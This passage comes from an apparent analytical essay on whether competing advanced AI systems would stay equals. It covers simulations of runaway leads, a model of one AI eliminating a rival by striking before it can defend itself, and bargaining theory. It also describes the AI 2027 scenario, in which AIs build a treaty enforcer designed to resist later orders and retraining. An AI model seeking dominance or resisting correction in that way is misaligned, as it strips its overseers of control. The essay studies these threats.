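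In Sytsma's model, some forces widen the gap between two competing blocs. Better AI makes wider use worthwhile, wider use provides experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Other forces narrow the gap, such as imitation by the follower and hardware shortages that keep the leader from using its technology fully.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of this competition, each covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and the strength of each force varied at random. The model tended towards convergence in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. When capital moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a gap this large from 46 to 62 percent.

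These shares depend on the range of values that Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. One value determines whether a lead in technology feeds its own growth. Sytsma drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of all runs, but it was positive in 96 percent of the runs with a 100-fold gap. If such self-reinforcement is unlikely, extreme outcomes should be far less common than in these runs. The model also leaves out alliances, which could help a follower resist the leader.

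The follower has a better chance of preventing an extreme gap if the technology does not reinforce itself. In the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap, Sytsma introduced restrictions on the leader when it was five times as rich as the follower. The strictest restrictions, representing tight controls on computing hardware and its supply, prevented that gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of those with it.

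### Whether the leader could disarm its rivals

To remove a rival by force, the leader has to strike before the rival can defend itself. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between a first powerful AI system and a second. In the simplest version, the first system eliminates the second if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose A needs 30 days to prepare an attack, B arrives 15 days after A, and B needs 3 days to prepare a defence. B is ready on day 18, so both survive. If A instead needs only 6 days and B arrives 60 days after A, A can strike before B starts preparing its defence.

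Two equally capable systems may not both survive. If A and B arrive on the same day, and an attack takes 5 days to prepare but a defence takes 10, either can destroy the other by attacking. Peers can coexist in this model only if they can defend themselves at least as quickly as they can attack, or if neither wants to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker, based on cybersecurity research. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all the flaws, so heavy investment may shift the advantage to defence.

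The pace of progress has no direct effect in this model. Bostrom had argued that pace matters when progress accelerates. In his example, AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine months of slower progress and then three of very fast progress. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't reflect this advantage, because an attack's success depends only on the three times, not on the attacker's relative ability. They acknowledge that Bostrom's point would apply if greater ability improved an attack's odds.

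A leader that could attack might still decide against it. A failed attack could bring retaliation or lose the leader valuable trade. Complete victory also becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If the leader had an 80 percent chance of defeating each of four rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating all four would be 41 percent.

An AI system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, since a rival that is ahead could strike while the system prepares its own attack. This uncertainty favours caution and therefore peace. In Fearon's model, by contrast, uncertainty about an opponent's willingness to fight can cause war, because a party that underestimates it may demand too much.

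Most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's analysis assumes that the AI systems don't bargain. Their reason is a version of the gunslingers' problem, in which B gains nothing by making concessions if A would still benefit from attacking afterwards. They accept that A might keep an agreement if it had enough to gain from trade, which would make it more likely that several systems survive.

### Why leads may stay small

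New technologies usually spread. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones. In a contribution to the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a better technology makes slower progress than the rest of the world, unless its advantage makes up for its smaller size. He adds that the group will usually sell the technology, because a technology is more valuable when more people use it.

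Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His argument is weaker now because the leading AI companies have grown. A company that spends $50 billion a year would reach the same output by becoming only 200 times as productive.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build, so somebody would build it first. That version would already transform the economy and military power, so the final improvement would have less effect. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even that four-year doubling would mean average growth of about 19 percent a year.

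*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that if AI progress is gradual, no single party would have much control over the outcome, except a few very large actors such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest companies. Such a world could contain equally capable AI systems, but Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Hanson doubted that a single idea would put one project far ahead. Grace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He thought getting many details right mattered more. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks incidental predictions from their debate and concludes that Hanson's were probably a little more accurate. But those predictions concerned the period before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky expects the world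 to look fairly normal until shortly before the leap to superintelligence. Gradual progress so far therefore does not settle their dispute.

Followers can also learn from the leader's products. *Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much easier than discovering how to build the stronger model. The follower needs access to those answers, so a company can protect its lead from distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

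Slow training also limits how far a leading company can get ahead. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a company with a three-month lead can finish at most one before its rival starts training the equivalent model. New data centres and power supplies take even longer to build. These delays would matter less if a system could improve without a new training run, either through better supporting software or by learning new skills as it worked.

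Several weaker systems could also combine against the leader. Suppose A is 1.4 times as capable as each of two rivals, and allies' abilities add up. A has a 59 percent chance of winning against either rival alone, but a 41 percent chance against both together. If A were 8 times as capable as each, it would still have an 80 percent chance against the pair. A coalition can therefore preserve a balance of power when leads are small, but not if rapid progress has already made them large. Its members must also trust each other enough to share the burdens and risks of resisting A.

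Rivals might instead try to slow the leader down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium the countries sabotage each other. The prospect of new weapons and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Sabotage could keep the two sides close in ability, but it could also start a fight that bargaining is meant to prevent.

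In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project could become dominant even if progress was gradual and widely shared. Sytsma cites this argument, but Kokotajlo later added a note saying it contained a big mistake. Sytsma's own model supports the same conclusion better, though how well depends on how strong the feedback loops turn out to be.

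### Equals that merge

Even if peers existed, they might not stay separate for long, because they could build a joint successor to pursue the goals of both. Bostrom describes other ways for a singleton to form without conquest. Advanced agents might all come to accept fundamentally the same values, or they might adopt a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents followed such a code and could detect violations, outsiders would have a selfish reason to adopt it.

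Peers could also merge only their interests. On the same day as Yudkowsky's post, Hanson suggested that groups in conflict could buy shares in each other. If A and B each held half of the other's gains, each would end up with 50 of the 100 units however they divided the total, so they would have no reason to fight over the division as long as both honoured the arrangement.

Bargaining theory remains relevant even if AI systems can merge, because separate systems would first have to agree on the terms. This might be their most important negotiation, and it could also be their last if they reached an agreement.

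### The leading models in late 2026

The best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google get similar scores on general tests, and their ranking changes quickly. But models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in particular skills. In the PieArena contests, for example, Grok 3 was a middling negotiator even though it got most of its calculations wrong.

"Equal ability" may therefore have no single meaning. If A were better at attacking computer systems and B at predicting markets, they might be peers in a trade negotiation but not in a fight. Uneven strengths can create more opportunities for trade, since each system can do what the other does badly. They can also make a fight more likely, because if each system judges its chances by the tests on which it does best, both may expect to win, as in the earlier case where each put its own chances at 65 percent.

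The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. If the lag were six months and ability doubled every six months, the leader would be twice as capable. By the table's reasoning, it would win two fights out of three and accept no less than 57 of the 100 units. The gap could widen because of a shortage of computing power or narrow through distillation.

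Public scores leave out unreleased models, which could be further apart in ability than the public ones or closer together. If companies hold back their best models for longer, rivals will also have less chance to learn from them. Buyers of AI services can still choose among several similar systems, but outsiders can't tell from public rankings whether the most powerful systems have equals.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

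In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems would improve AI, and each generation would speed up the next. Such an explosion is the development most likely to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Forecasts of its speed differ widely. Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap, while Christiano thinks gradual progress is more likely.

Even in an intelligence explosion, the leader may take years to become dominant. Among Sytsma's simulated runs that reached a 100-fold income gap, those with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average, and the others took longer. Sytsma set the upper limit for self-reinforcement by assuming that rivals would learn from the leader and imitate it, so that only a quarter of the extra speed from automating AI research would remain as a lasting lead. If rivals could copy less, the gap could grow faster.

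The gap in ability between the leading systems will depend on both the speed of progress and how far one developer lags behind another. Two companies that start intelligence explosions a week apart could remain close even if progress is very fast. If ability doubled every two weeks, a one-week lag would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable, the same ratio as a three-month lag with doublings every six months.

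### Bargaining before and after one side pulls ahead

If equality is likely to be temporary, the best time for a deal may be before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. In its example, each side has an even chance of winning the race. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each side values every doubling equally.

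With those preferences, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 and going from 100 to 10,000 are both hundredfold increases. Both sides would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 units each. Both would still accept an even split as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

This range is much wider than in the earlier example, where A rejected an even split once its chance of winning passed 60 percent. A valued every unit equally in that example, so it had much less reason to avoid a gamble. Whether a leading AI system would share equally therefore depends on its attitude to risk as well as its lead. But even with Forethought's preferences, a leader with a 99 percent chance of winning would demand at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units.

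An early agreement would also have to survive after one side became stronger. The stronger side could then gain by breaking it, and would have little to fear from sanctions or damage to its reputation. Forethought suggests that the parties could grow at the same pace and monitor each other, so that neither could ever win by a single betrayal. Such an agreement would have to keep the parties roughly equal as well as divide the resources.

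*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a bargain between unequal AI systems. The most powerful AI belongs to a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and the second most powerful to a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. The two AIs agree on a treaty and design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 is meant to keep enforcing the treaty regardless of any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

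Fearon's model explains why unequal systems might reach such a deal, although the scenario does not show that they usually would. Suppose the American AI would win a fight 89 percent of the time, and each side would lose 10 of the 100 units by fighting. The Chinese AI would accept as little as 1 unit, and the American AI would concede up to 21. Both prefer any division in that range to a fight, although the weaker system gets at most 21 units.

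The weaker system could improve its position by making a fight more damaging to the stronger one. If the American AI stood to lose 50 units instead of 10, it would accept as little as 39, and an even split would be possible again. Forethought notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons to keep both superpowers vulnerable. Two AI systems of unequal ability might likewise have to bargain almost as equals if neither could protect itself from the other.
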